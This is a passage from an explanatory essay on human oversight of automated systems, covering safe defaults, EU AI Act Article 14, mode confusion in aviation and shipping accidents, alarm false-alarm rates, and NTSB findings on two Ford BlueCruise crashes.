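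Chiodo and colleagues think SCHUFA could have avoided the problem by consulting the bank during the calculation, for instance about whether an applicant's postcode was relevant. This might help, though bank staff could answer ten questions as automatically as one. Chiodo and colleagues also write that SCHUFA violated Article 22. That goes further than the ruling, which left a court in Wiesbaden to determine whether German law contained a valid exception.

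### Six ways to close a gap

If a person can't act in time, reminding them of their duty achieves nothing, and the system itself has to change.

The easiest change is often to give the system a safe default, which is what it does if no one responds. At the waterworks, an automatic signal from the river authority could close the intake unless the operator cancelled it. The plant's tank holds six hours' supply, so a false alarm would do little harm and the operator would have time to drive in. A safe default doesn't depend on anyone's attention, but some systems have no safe way to stop. An aircraft can't stop in the air, and Waymo's cars blocked streets and fire crews by waiting. People may also switch the safeguard off if it stops the system too often for no reason.

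The waterworks could instead take river water only while the operator is on site, and use a reservoir at night. Narrowing the operating range this way keeps the system out of conditions in which nobody can respond, and it needs little new technology. But the system then does less of what it was built to do. It must also detect its limits reliably, and each limit it reaches while running may require a person to take over again.

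Designers can also reverse the roles, so that a person does the work while a machine watches for mistakes. The person stays in practice, and boredom doesn't affect the monitoring. Ground proximity warning systems do this for pilots, and enhanced versions give an urgent warning 20 to 30 seconds before a possible collision with terrain. But the person must still respond correctly. *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005) describes the crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. When the warning sounded, the pilots immediately pulled up and applied full power, but they forgot to retract the speed brakes and hit a mountain. Reversing the roles also means the person must do the work that automation was supposed to take away.

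Under shared control, person and machine act at the same time, as when a lane-keeping system nudges the steering wheel while the driver steers. This keeps the driver involved and avoids an abrupt takeover, but it can go wrong if the two work towards different goals. In 1994, the pilot of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya accidentally selected a go-around, in which the autopilot climbs away from the runway, and then kept trying to land. Inagaki explains that the autopilot treated the pilot's inputs as a disturbance and countered them with the stabilizer, until the aircraft stalled and crashed. Nobody intended this as shared control, but any system that shares control needs a rule for resolving such conflicts.

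Inagaki proposes giving the machine authority when the person can't act in time. One example is a system for combat aircraft that warns the pilot of an imminent collision with the ground, and pulls up by itself if the pilot doesn't respond. Another is engine failure during takeoff, when pilots should abandon the takeoff below a critical speed, known as V1, and continue above it. Inagaki used a mathematical model to argue that the pilot should decide well below V1, but that the computer should decide just below V1, where the pilot may hesitate.

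A simpler calculation gives the gist. Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real, *h* the chance that a person would deal with it in time, *M* the cost of failing to act, and *F* the cost of acting needlessly. Ignoring the person's own false alarms, leaving the decision to the person costs *p*(1 − *h*)*M* on average, and letting the machine act costs (1 − *p*)*F*. The machine should therefore act if

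*p*(1 − *h*)*M* > (1 − *p*)*F*

As time runs out, *h* falls towards zero and the case for letting the machine act gets stronger, but it may never be strong enough. Suppose that four in five jumps in flow at the waterworks are burst pipes, that an uncontrolled burst costs $50,000, and that cutting off firefighters costs $1 million. Even if no operator could respond, the left side is 0.8 × $50,000 = $40,000, while the right side is 0.2 × $1 million = $200,000. The shutoff does more harm than good unless the plant is more than 95% sure that a pipe has burst. A lack of time for people to act therefore doesn't justify giving a machine authority if its trigger is unreliable, as MCAS's was.

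Inagaki acknowledges that automatic actions can surprise operators. To reduce this risk, he suggests a level of automation at which the machine announces what it is about to do and then immediately does it. He also thinks operators could approve such emergency actions in advance.

The last option is to remove the human role and say so, as carmakers do with airbags. The maker can then spend the money that would have gone to a nominal supervisor on better sensors. But the system loses a person who might cope with a situation the designers never imagined, as the crew of Lion Air flight 043 did.

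The waterworks should probably adopt the safe default for spills and disable the automatic shutoff until it can tell a burst pipe from a fire.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Removing the human role may not always be legal. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk, which *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes as including some used in education, hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, supervisors must be able to:

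- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state

For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are exempt.

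Sterz and colleagues call the list a loose collection. The stop button is concrete, whereas understanding the system's limits could mean many things. They also note that the list names only one of many psychological biases and leaves out understanding the system's inputs.

Another weakness is that Article 14 refers to systems and not to their individual functions. A provider might satisfy a checklist with a stop button that works for nearly all of a system's functions but is useless for one that finishes in 20 seconds. The requirement that oversight be effective may rule this out, but courts will have to decide what "effective" means. Compliance tests could range from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether the oversight works. A sensible compromise would be to reserve the experiments for the functions that could do the most harm.

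Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of certain regulated products. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Machinery and civil aviation will get comparable requirements through their own legislation.

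### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who protects a technology by absorbing the blame for a failure, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Chiodo and colleagues, citing her 2019 paper, warn that a nominal supervisor can keep a faulty system in service this way. They consider the Uber crash in Tempe an example, because the operator was held criminally liable and the company was not, although the NTSB had faulted both.

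We can judge such cases by the conditions for effective oversight. Sterz and colleagues argue that people are morally responsible for an outcome only if they had causal power over it, epistemic access to the relevant facts, and self-control. By that standard, the waterworks operator could not be morally responsible for a shutoff that left the fire brigade without water.

Responsibility for harm is harder to assign when a person and a machine have influenced each other many times, because it is harder to tell whose contribution caused it. Chiodo and colleagues, who recommend such arrangements, concede this and suggest learning from British cases about mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Several employers had exposed the workers, and no one could establish which exposure had caused the disease. The courts held employers liable for having increased the risk, sometimes in proportion to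 how long each had exposed the worker. Years of exposure are easy to count, but there is no equivalent measure for dividing blame between an operator and a software company.

It would be fairer to settle responsibility for each function before anything goes wrong. If a spill reached the waterworks at night, the operator named in the emergency plan would be 45 minutes away. Most of the blame should go to whoever approved the plan.

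## Showing which mode is active and who is responsible

Someone with the time and power to correct a machine also has to know that the job is theirs at that moment. In a system with several modes, a duty can pass from the machine to the person without the person touching anything. The operator therefore needs an indication, such as a word on a screen or a light, that makes five things clear:

- **The active mode.**
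- **What that mode will and won't do.** A driver using cruise control, for instance, needs to know whether it brakes for stationary cars.
- **What will change it**, including anything that can end the mode without a command.
- **What comes next.**
- **Which duties now belong to the person.**

An airliner's display typically shows an abbreviation for the active mode, and sometimes for the mode due to follow it. Pilots have to supply the rest from memory, which many can't do reliably. In *Understanding Pilots’ Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain events in which automation behaved unexpectedly. When an aircraft overshot a sharp turn onto its approach path, 83% gave only acceptable explanations, compared with 21% when an aircraft missed the altitude limits on a programmed descent. Flying experience made no measurable difference.

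Mauro and colleagues want pilots to learn what each mode controls, what data it uses, what its targets are, and what it does when it reaches or misses them. Pilots can easily overlook the data a mode uses. For example, the crew of Turkish Airlines flight 1951 could read "RETARD" correctly without knowing that the mode depended on a faulty altimeter.

### Commanded and automatic changes

Operators command some mode changes, as when a pilot presses a button to start a descent. Other changes are automatic, as when an autopilot levels off at the selected altitude, or when a Boeing 737's autopilot stops holding the pilot's chosen climb rate because holding it would make the aircraft too slow.

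It is harder to tell which mode is active and who is responsible when the same command has different effects at different times. On the Airbus A320 of 1990, selecting a lower altitude could switch the aircraft to a mode that idled the engines and ignored programmed altitude limits, but only if the autopilot was already levelling off at another altitude. The researchers Nadine Sarter and David Woods think this contributed to a crash at Bangalore that year. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact.

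The Flight Safety Foundation wants pilots to be able to say at any time what they told the aircraft to do, whether it is doing that, and what they planned for it to do next. Because the aircraft can make changes automatically, pilots also need to know what it might do without being told.

In the early 1990s, Sarter and Woods tested how well pilots could answer such questions. Twenty airline pilots each flew an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen had flown this kind of aircraft for about 1,000 hours on average, and the other six were finishing their training. Few had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route, but unusual situations exposed large gaps:

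- **Abandoning a takeoff at 40 knots.** Below 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes the throttles forward again unless the pilot disconnects it. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out this step when they described what they would do.
- **Leaving the automatic approach mode.** Air traffic control might require this to avoid a collision. Seven pilots knew no way to do it, and only three knew all three ways.
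- **Predicting the display.** Only five pilots expected both of the autothrottle modes that appear during takeoff.
- **Losing the glideslope signal**, the radio beam that guides the descent. The glideslope indication simply disappeared, and some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at that display.

Sarter and Woods also saw seven of the pilots enter a new target, such as an altitude, and forget to switch on the mode needed to reach it. Pilots still in training made nine of the 11 errors of this kind.

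Many of these results come from questions researchers asked pilots during the flight, so they measure knowledge more than behaviour. Some pilots who missed the takeoff step said they would have held the throttles back by hand. The disappearing glideslope is better evidence about displays. It shows that designers should mark a failure by adding something to the screen rather than removing something.

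### Looking at the mode without understanding it

Sarter later worked with Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens on an experiment that tracked where pilots looked. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator for an hour, with an experimenter playing the other pilot (Mumaw, 2000, *What's it doing now?*).

When a mode changes on this aircraft, a green box appears around the new mode's name for ten seconds. *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness* (Mumaw, Billman and Feary, 2020) reports how often the pilots failed to look at the new mode within 20 seconds.

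| Type of change | Not looked at within 20 seconds |
| --- | --- |
| The pilot made it | 34% |
| Automatic and expected | 31% |
| Automatic and less expected | 40% |

The pilots checked the mode changes they made themselves no more reliably than the automatic changes they expected. They may have felt they already knew the result, but the pilots who forgot to switch on a mode in the earlier experiment presumably felt the same.

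A 2006 experiment by Björklund and colleagues had similar results. Six crews each flew twice from Amsterdam to London in a 737 simulator. For 40% of the 418 mode changes with usable eye-tracking data, nobody looked at the new mode within 20 seconds. Airline policy required pilots to look at each new mode and then call it out, but they made only 146 callouts for 521 changes, and in 114 of those callouts the pilot spoke before looking. In those cases, pilots were probably announcing the mode they expected, so the callouts did not serve as a check on the actual mode.

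Mumaw and colleagues found that, apart from the instrument showing the aircraft's pitch and bank, the two pilots tend to divide their attention in similar ways, so they will often miss the same change. A second pilot therefore helps less than if the two missed changes independently. In that case, if each missed 35% of changes, both would miss only about 12%.

Pilots who looked at a mode did not always question it either. In the 747 experiment, the researchers displayed a false mode three times per flight, for several minutes each time. Pilots looked at it in 31 of the 60 cases and called it out as wrong only once. The researchers also put the aircraft into a real mode that would keep it at cruising altitude when it was time to descend. Four of the 20 pilots made sure they were in the right mode before then. Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand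 Operator Awareness* that nine others looked at the wrong mode and did nothing, and that many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised.

Eye tracking is an imperfect measure of what pilots notice, because a pilot can notice a change without looking directly at it, or look at a display while thinking about something else. Mumaw and Billman therefore suggest that the pilot's control actions may be the best measure, because a correct action usually means that the pilot noticed the mode and understood it. By that measure, only 20% of the pilots passed the descent test.

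### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 and ran aground near Nantucket the next night with 1,509 people aboard. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the ship was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

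About 52 minutes after departure, the GPS antenna cable had come apart. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. The NTSB found that the autopilot was not programmed to detect this change, so it kept steering by the estimate and stopped correcting for wind and current. BoatTest's *The Plight of M/V Royal Majesty* mentions a brief alarm, which nobody noticed while the ship was leaving harbour, and a small "DR" on the receiver's display.

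Those letters were there for about 34 hours. An error of 17 miles over that time averages about half a mile per hour, too slow to notice from the bridge on the open sea. Checking the autopilot against the GPS would not have revealed the error, because both used the same wrong position.

Ladkin, Sanders and Stuphorn (2003) note that the ship also had a receiver for Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system. Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal* reports that Loran-C data confirmed the ship's true position after the grounding. As with the two sensors on the 737 MAX, an automatic comparison would probably have exposed the fault without anyone having to notice two small letters.

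The officers missed other chances. A lookout reported "blue and white water dead ahead", and the second officer acknowledged the report but did nothing. The crew had left the depth alarm set to zero metres below the keel, so it could not give warning before the ship touched bottom. Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* explains that the alarm would have sounded as the ship crossed earlier shoals if it had been at the proper setting of three metres.

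In its *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the cruise line, the NTSB named the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge as part of the probable cause. It also blamed weak international standards for training and for the design and testing of such systems. The second criticism matters at least as much, because one device had changed mode and marked its data as invalid, but the device that relied on those data kept operating as before.

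### Asiana Airlines flight 214

On 6 July 2013, Asiana flight 214, a Boeing 777, hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco, and three of the 307 people aboard died. The pilots' main flight displays showed the active mode, whereas the officers of the *Royal Majesty* could have overlooked a small label on a separate receiver.

The crew were landing by eye in good weather and were too high. The pilot flying selected flight level change mode to descend faster. But the crew had already set a higher altitude in case they had to abandon the landing, so the aircraft began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. In that mode, moving the levers by hand put the autothrottle into "HOLD", in which it leaves the levers where the pilot put them and does not control speed.

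The display showed "HOLD" for more than a minute, but the NTSB's 2014 report on the crash concluded that none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change. In most situations, the 777's autothrottle adds power by itself if the aircraft gets too slow, and the pilot flying expected it to do so here. The speed fell more than 30 knots below its target of 137 knots. By the time the crew tried to climb away, they were less than 100 feet up and could no longer avoid the crash.

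The NTSB attributed the crash mainly to the crew's handling of the descent, their poor monitoring of airspeed and their delay in abandoning the landing. It named the complexity of the automation, and inadequate descriptions of it in Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training, as contributing factors. The airspeed was on the display, so any of the pilots could have prevented the crash without knowing which mode was active. But a busy pilot who believes the autothrottle is protecting the speed has a reason to look elsewhere.

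The next table compares the two labels with the five things an indication should make clear.

| What the operator needed to know | "DR" on the ship | "HOLD" on the aircraft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Active mode | Shown in small letters | Shown on the main flight display |
| What it will not do | Correct for wind and current | Add power if the speed falls |
| What will change it | Restoring the GPS signal | Selecting another autothrottle mode |
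| What comes next | A growing error in position | A falling speed, with the engines at idle |
| The person's duty | Find the position by other means | Control the speed |

Both labels showed only the first item. A pilot could also easily take "HOLD" to mean that the autothrottle is holding the speed. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* traces mode problems to misidentifying the mode, misunderstanding how it behaves, and having difficulty predicting what it will do. Larger letters would help only with misidentification, while a message such as "SPEED NOT CONTROLLED" would help with all three and show pilots that they are responsible for controlling the speed.

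### Finding mode confusion before an accident

Designers can look for this kind of confusion in advance with *model checking*, in which a program examines every state that a model can reach. The computer scientist John Rushby applied it to mode confusion in a 2002 paper. The designer writes one model of the machine and another of the operator's beliefs about it. The program runs both through the same events and searches for a point where they don't match.

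Rushby used it on a case described earlier, in which an MD-88 airliner climbed past 5,000 feet after an adjustment disarmed its target altitude. A simplified version is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose an autopilot has four modes:

- **Climb:** it is climbing and will level off at the target altitude.
- **Capture:** it is close to the target and has begun to level off.
- **Level:** it is flying at the target altitude.
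- **Open climb:** it is climbing with no target.

Three events are possible: the aircraft nears the target, it reaches the target, or the pilot turns the knob that sets the rate of climb. A dash means the event cannot occur in that mode.

| Mode | Nears target | Reaches target | Pilot turns knob |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Climb | Capture | – | Climb |
| Capture | – | Level | Open climb |
| Level | – | – | Level |
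| Open climb | Open climb | Open climb | Open climb |

The pilot has a simpler picture, with only two states. The aircraft "will level off" until it reaches the target, and then it "is level". The first state covers the climb and capture modes, and the second covers the level mode. The pilot thinks the knob only changes how fast the aircraft climbs.

The search starts with the machine in climb and tries each event in turn, keeping track of the mode and the belief together.

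| Events | Machine | Pilot's belief | Do they agree? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Climb | Will level off | Yes |
| Nears target | Capture | Will level off | Yes |
| Nears, reaches | Level | Is level | Yes |
| Nears, knob | Open climb | Will level off | **No** |
| Nears, knob, reaches | Open climb | Is level | **No** |

Every other sequence leads back to one of these five combinations, so the search is complete. Confusion can arise after as few as two events. Turning the knob is harmless at any other time, so a pilot could do it for years without learning that it can cancel the target.

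One remedy is to change the machine so that turning the knob during capture alters the rate of climb and keeps the target. If the designer runs the search again, it finds only the first three combinations, all of which agree. Another remedy is to display "target cancelled" and teach pilots what it means. The models then agree too, but they disagree again if the designer allows for the pilot missing the message. The designer should allow for this, because airline pilots failed to look at roughly a third of mode changes within 20 seconds.

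Real systems need a computer because the combinations multiply. Twenty settings with three modes each have 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, combinations.

Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed a related method that also checks whether the display and manual give the operator enough information. It looks for three faults: the operator is mistaken about which mode the machine is in, the machine can change in a way that the operator doesn't know about, or the operator expects an option that isn't available. The first MD-88 remedy removes a change that the operator doesn't know about, whereas the second is meant to make the operator aware of it.

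*Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) explains that formal analysis can prove that a property holds in every situation the model covers, while simulation tests only selected scenarios. It also points out that people are much harder to model than machines.

The method's main weakness is that operators' beliefs vary. Rushby suggested taking these beliefs from human factors experts, training materials or simple requirements for consistency, but the pilots whom Mauro and colleagues questioned explained the same events so differently that no single model could represent them all. A designer can check several likely misunderstandings but may still miss the important one.

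The simple version also leaves out time, workload and how likely each sequence is, so it can't distinguish a minor problem that occurs daily from a fatal one. It finds only faults that follow from the events in the model. A model of the *Royal Majesty*'s bridge would have exposed the problem only if it had included the antenna cable coming loose. Even so, the method suits rare functions, because a search finds a combination that occurs once in a million flights as easily as one that occurs every day.

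### Choosing how to show the mode

The most common design is a persistent display, which lets operators check the mode at any time but doesn't ensure that they do. It is also the design with the most evidence against relying on it alone.

A distinct signal at each mode change can reach people who are looking elsewhere. In 1999, Sklar and Sarter found in a flight simulation that a vibration on the wrist helped people detect unexpected mode changes more often and more quickly than visual cues alone. Nikolic and Sarter reported similar benefits in 2001 from visual signals at the edge of the pilot's view. But Björklund's crews had about 43 mode changes per flight on a route of roughly an hour, and people would soon stop noticing a buzz for each one. It makes more sense to reserve a strong signal for the few changes that give the person a new duty.

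Physical feedback lets people feel the mode without looking. Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton (1992) found that people using a text editor made fewer errors when they had to hold down a foot pedal to stay in a mode than when a visual cue on the screen showed the mode. The pedal works because keeping the mode on takes continuous effort, whereas a control that stays where someone left it is easier to forget. Flight 214's thrust levers were at idle, but this did not alert the crew in time.

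If the operator must confirm each mode change, the system can't change mode without them. But in Olson and Sarter's 2001 research, pilots who had to approve the automation's proposals often failed to detect conflicts with their own goals, so approval did not ensure that they understood what they were agreeing to. Confirmation is also unsuitable for changes that must protect the aircraft within seconds.

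Having fewer modes leaves fewer opportunities for confusion. Sarter and Woods recommend it but acknowledge that customers want different features and that different conditions favour different modes. The evidence for it comes mostly from accidents and formal models, because a fair experiment would need two versions of a system that do the same job with different numbers of modes.

| Option | Does it depend on the operator looking? | Main drawback | Evidence |
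| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persistent display | Yes | Pilots often don't look | Simulator tests with airline pilots |
| Signal at each change | Less | Too many signals | Simulator tests |
| Physical feedback | No | Easy to ignore if it takes no effort | Tests with text editing |
| Confirmation | Yes | Delay and careless approval | Tests with pilots |
| Fewer modes | No | Less flexibility | Mainly accidents and formal models |

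Designers should probably start by removing any mode change that contradicts what a sensible operator would expect, such as the knob that cancels the target. They can then use a strong signal for changes that hand over a duty and a persistent display for everything else. None of these experiments tested that combination. Most used sessions of no more than a few hours, so they can't show whether people would still notice a signal they feel once a year.

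### Principles and rules

*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) offers 14 heuristics drawn from a review of 120 articles. One, which covers most of the five items at the start of this section, is that a display should convey the current mode, its goals, how the system works in it and what will cause a mode change. The display should also clearly signal each change and keep the current mode permanently visible. Another is that users should be able to predict what the system will do next.

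A third, more demanding one is that the display should reveal when the system's information about the world is wrong, even if the system can't detect the error. Jalaeian and colleagues suggest showing the system's output alongside related information. On the *Royal Majesty*, this could have meant plotting the GPS and Loran-C positions on the same chart, where the officers would have seen them slowly drift apart.

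Some of the heuristics are in tension. One is to interrupt people sparingly, because a misleading interruption can do harm, but the rule about modes calls for clear notice of every change. Another requires that users always be able to take full control, and its example of a violation is the 737 MAX. Flight 610 showed that such control is of little use to a crew who can't tell which function is active.

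Eight practitioners used a draft of the heuristics to assess five designs, and another 13 then assessed two technologies each. Jalaeian and colleagues revised the wording after each round. These trials suggest that designers can apply the heuristics, but Jalaeian and colleagues accept that nobody has yet established whether using them produces better systems.

US weapons policy makes similar principles mandatory. The current version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, from January 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to have an interface that is "readily understandable to trained operators", so that they can make informed decisions about using the weapon. Training must teach them what the system can and can't do in realistic conditions. The department must also be able to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. A weapon that can't complete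 an engagement within the limits its commander intended must end the engagement or prompt the operator for more input, which amounts to a safe default.

The directive leaves "readily understandable" open to interpretation, and an easily understood display can still mislead. The Patriot operators of 2003 easily understood a symbol that marked an aircraft as an enemy, but they needed to see how weak the evidence for that label was.

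## Alerts and attention monitoring

Designers often add an alert for events that people are unlikely to notice. How useful the alert is depends on how rare the event is.

Suppose a hazard is present in 1 of every 10,000 checks, and an alarm sounds for 99% of hazards and 1% of harmless checks. In a million checks, the alarm will sound for 99 of the 100 hazards and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless checks. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, or about 1%, will be real.

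If *p* is the share of checks with a hazard, *H* the hit rate and *F* the false alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = *pH* / (*pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

For half of the alarms to be real, *F* must be about as small as *p*, or roughly 1 in 10,000 here. A designer can achieve this by raising the alarm's threshold, but the alarm will then miss more real events. This table uses the same bell-curve model as the earlier calculation for human observers.

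| Share of alarms that are real | Hazards caught, out of 100 | False alarms per million checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 99 | 9,999 |
| 50% | 81 | 81 |
| 90% | 62 | 7 |

Someone who investigates 100 alarms and finds one hazard soon learns to ignore the alarm. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* attributes the many false alarms in safety work to a fail-safe approach, in which designers set thresholds very low so that the alarm misses as few hazards as possible.

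Ignoring an alarm that is usually false can still be a mistake. Even if only 1% of alarms are real, a hazard is about 100 times more likely than usual when one sounds. That justifies a one-second glance at the road, but not an emergency stop. A system that prompts someone to look can therefore give many more false alarms than one that applies the brakes.

Designers of automatic braking often deal with false alarms by suppressing the response. Suppose a car's radar picks up a sign, a bridge or some other stationary object once a mile, and 1 in 10,000 of these objects is a stopped vehicle. With a false alarm rate of 1%, the car would brake for no reason about every 100 miles, and the car behind might run into it. Uber added its one-second delay to avoid this kind of needless braking.

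### Are false alarms worse than misses?

*Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler) distinguishes *compliance*, the tendency to act when an alarm sounds, from *reliance*, the tendency to do nothing while it is silent. In theory, false alarms should weaken compliance and misses should weaken reliance.

In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tested this idea with four groups of people flying a simulated drone. One group monitored the drone's systems without help, and another had a perfect automated monitor. The other two had monitors that were right 60% of the time, one prone to false alerts and the other to misses. The results were consistent with the theory.

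Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, asked whether false alarms do more harm than misses. In research they published in 2007, false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses reduced only reliance. People who hear many false alarms may come to distrust the whole device. In another experiment, each kind of error affected both responses, but false alarms mainly reduced compliance and misses mainly reduced reliance.

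Results for drivers are less consistent. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* found that participants complied less when false alarms were more frequent, but that they ignored warnings whether or not the warnings were fairly reliable. Some earlier simulator studies found similar compliance at different false alarm rates. One found an advantage to false alarms, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it failed to warn them.

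False alarms probably reduce compliance, but it is unclear by how much. Researchers need frequent hazards to collect enough data, so the alarms in their experiments are usually right far more than 1% of the time.

People hardly ever find out about misses, a disadvantage that short experiments can't easily capture. With the strictest threshold in the table, the alarm misses 38 of 100 hazards, yet its silence is still correct 99.996% of the time, compared with 99.9999% for the most lenient threshold. No driver could learn this difference from experience, so a driver may rely on the alarm equally at either threshold.

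### How BlueCruise divides the work

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes what happened when Ford chose fewer false alarms. In early 2024, two Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary vehicles at over 70 mph while BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, was controlling their steering and speed.

| | Hands-free | Hands-required |
| --- | --- | --- |
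| Where it works | Certain highways that Ford has mapped in detail | Most roads with clear lane markings |
| Top speed | 80 mph | 113 mph |
| How it monitors the driver | A camera tracks the driver's gaze | The camera, plus a sensor for force on the steering wheel |

In both modes, adaptive cruise control slows the car for moving traffic. But Ford designed it not to slow for stationary vehicles, meaning those the sensors have never detected moving, when the car is going faster than 65 mph. Ford told investigators that at long range the sensors are more likely to pick the wrong target, such as a sign or an overpass, and that braking suddenly for one could endanger other traffic. Ford warned in the owner's manual that the cruise control was not a collision avoidance system but did not mention the 65 mph rule.

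Automatic emergency braking is a separate function, and it was switched on in both cars. It needs the highest level of confidence from the camera and radar combined. According to the manual, it could detect vehicles at any speed the car could reach, though less well in some conditions, such as at night when a vehicle had no tail lights. But Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect any current system of this type to brake for a stationary vehicle in conditions like those of the two crashes, which included high speed and darkness.

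Drivers therefore had a duty that rarely arose and that Ford had never clearly explained. Ford told them to keep their eyes on the road at all times, so they were formally responsible for it. But a driver whose car had braked for stopped vehicles at 50 mph had no reason to expect it to behave differently at 70 mph.

Ford relied on the camera to keep drivers ready. The software treated a driver as distracted after five continuous seconds of looking away from the road, and a 0.2-second glance back at the road restarted the count.

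### San Antonio and Philadelphia

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Mach-E in hands-free mode was travelling at 75 mph on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. It hit a stationary Honda CR-V in the centre lane and killed the Honda's driver. The road was straight, lit and nearly empty, and the Honda would have been in view for about 12 seconds. Another driver had just changed lanes to avoid it.

The Ford driver was following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. The car warned him to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact. Neither warning escalated, so he must have looked up each time. In the last five seconds, he looked back and forth between the screen and the road:

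| Looking at | Seconds |
| --- | --- |
| Screen | 1.4 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Screen | 1.6 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Screen | 1.0 |
| Road | 0.2 |

He watched the road for one second in total, but the software classified him as attentive throughout. He later told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

The warning eight seconds before impact came early enough to prevent the crash. The car was then about 267 metres from the Honda and needed about 80 metres to stop with fairly hard braking. If the driver had kept his eyes on the road after the warning, he would have had more than five seconds to recognise the danger and start braking. But the warning was only about where he was looking, not about the stopped car ahead, so a quick glance at the road may have seemed enough.

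Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, another Mach-E in hands-free mode was travelling at 72 mph on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing in the road, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out of the car.

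The NTSB estimates that the Ford driver's blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. A blood test also found THC, the main psychoactive chemical in cannabis. Twenty-six seconds before the crash, the car warned her to look at the road. For the last five seconds, the software recorded with high confidence that she was looking at the road. But an image the driver-facing camera took two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel.

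Investigators tested this by having a man sit in the same position in a parked Mach-E and look at a phone. The software classed him as looking through the windshield whether he held the phone upright or sideways. The camera was mounted on the steering column and pointed at the driver's face, so it could not capture the area between the top of the wheel and the windshield.

This car's data also show that its collision avoidance systems did little. The sensors identified the Elantra as a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0 on a scale from 0 to 5. The software requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, about as late as Uber's alert in Tempe, and investigators could not tell whether the warning sounded. Neither the driver nor the car braked or steered to avoid the collision in either crash.

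### Causes, recommendations and Ford's position

The NTSB attributes the San Antonio crash to the driver's distraction, probably by the navigation screen, and attributes that distraction to overreliance on BlueCruise. It lists the inability of the car's systems to detect and respond to the Honda, and the Honda's position in the road, as contributing factors. That position may have been due to the impairment of the Honda's driver, whose blood alcohol level was nearly four times the Texas standard.

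In Philadelphia, it gives two causes for the driver's failure to respond: alcohol, perhaps made worse by cannabis, and distraction, probably by the phone. It traces the distraction to overreliance on BlueCruise and misuse of it. Speeding also contributed, as did Ford's failure to integrate its speed-limiting function properly with BlueCruise. That function can hold the car to within 20 mph of the posted limit, but drivers could use BlueCruise without it.

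The San Antonio crash is the better evidence about attention because the driver knew the car well and police found no sign that he was intoxicated. A drunk driver looking at a phone might have crashed with any Level 2 system, or even without a Level 2 system.

The NTSB recommends that Ford change its new cars in several ways:

- The monitor should add up short glances away from the road.
- It should distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone.
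- Its warnings should come at intervals that keep the time spent looking away as short as possible.
- BlueCruise should work only with automatic emergency braking switched on.
- The speed-limiting function should allow less speeding.

The NTSB (2026) also wants NHTSA to require better driver monitoring, recording of crash data and automatic notification of manufacturers after a crash. It wants the US Department of Transportation to issue guidelines that include top speeds based on what each system can handle. It sent these recommendations on 14 April and requested replies within 90 days.

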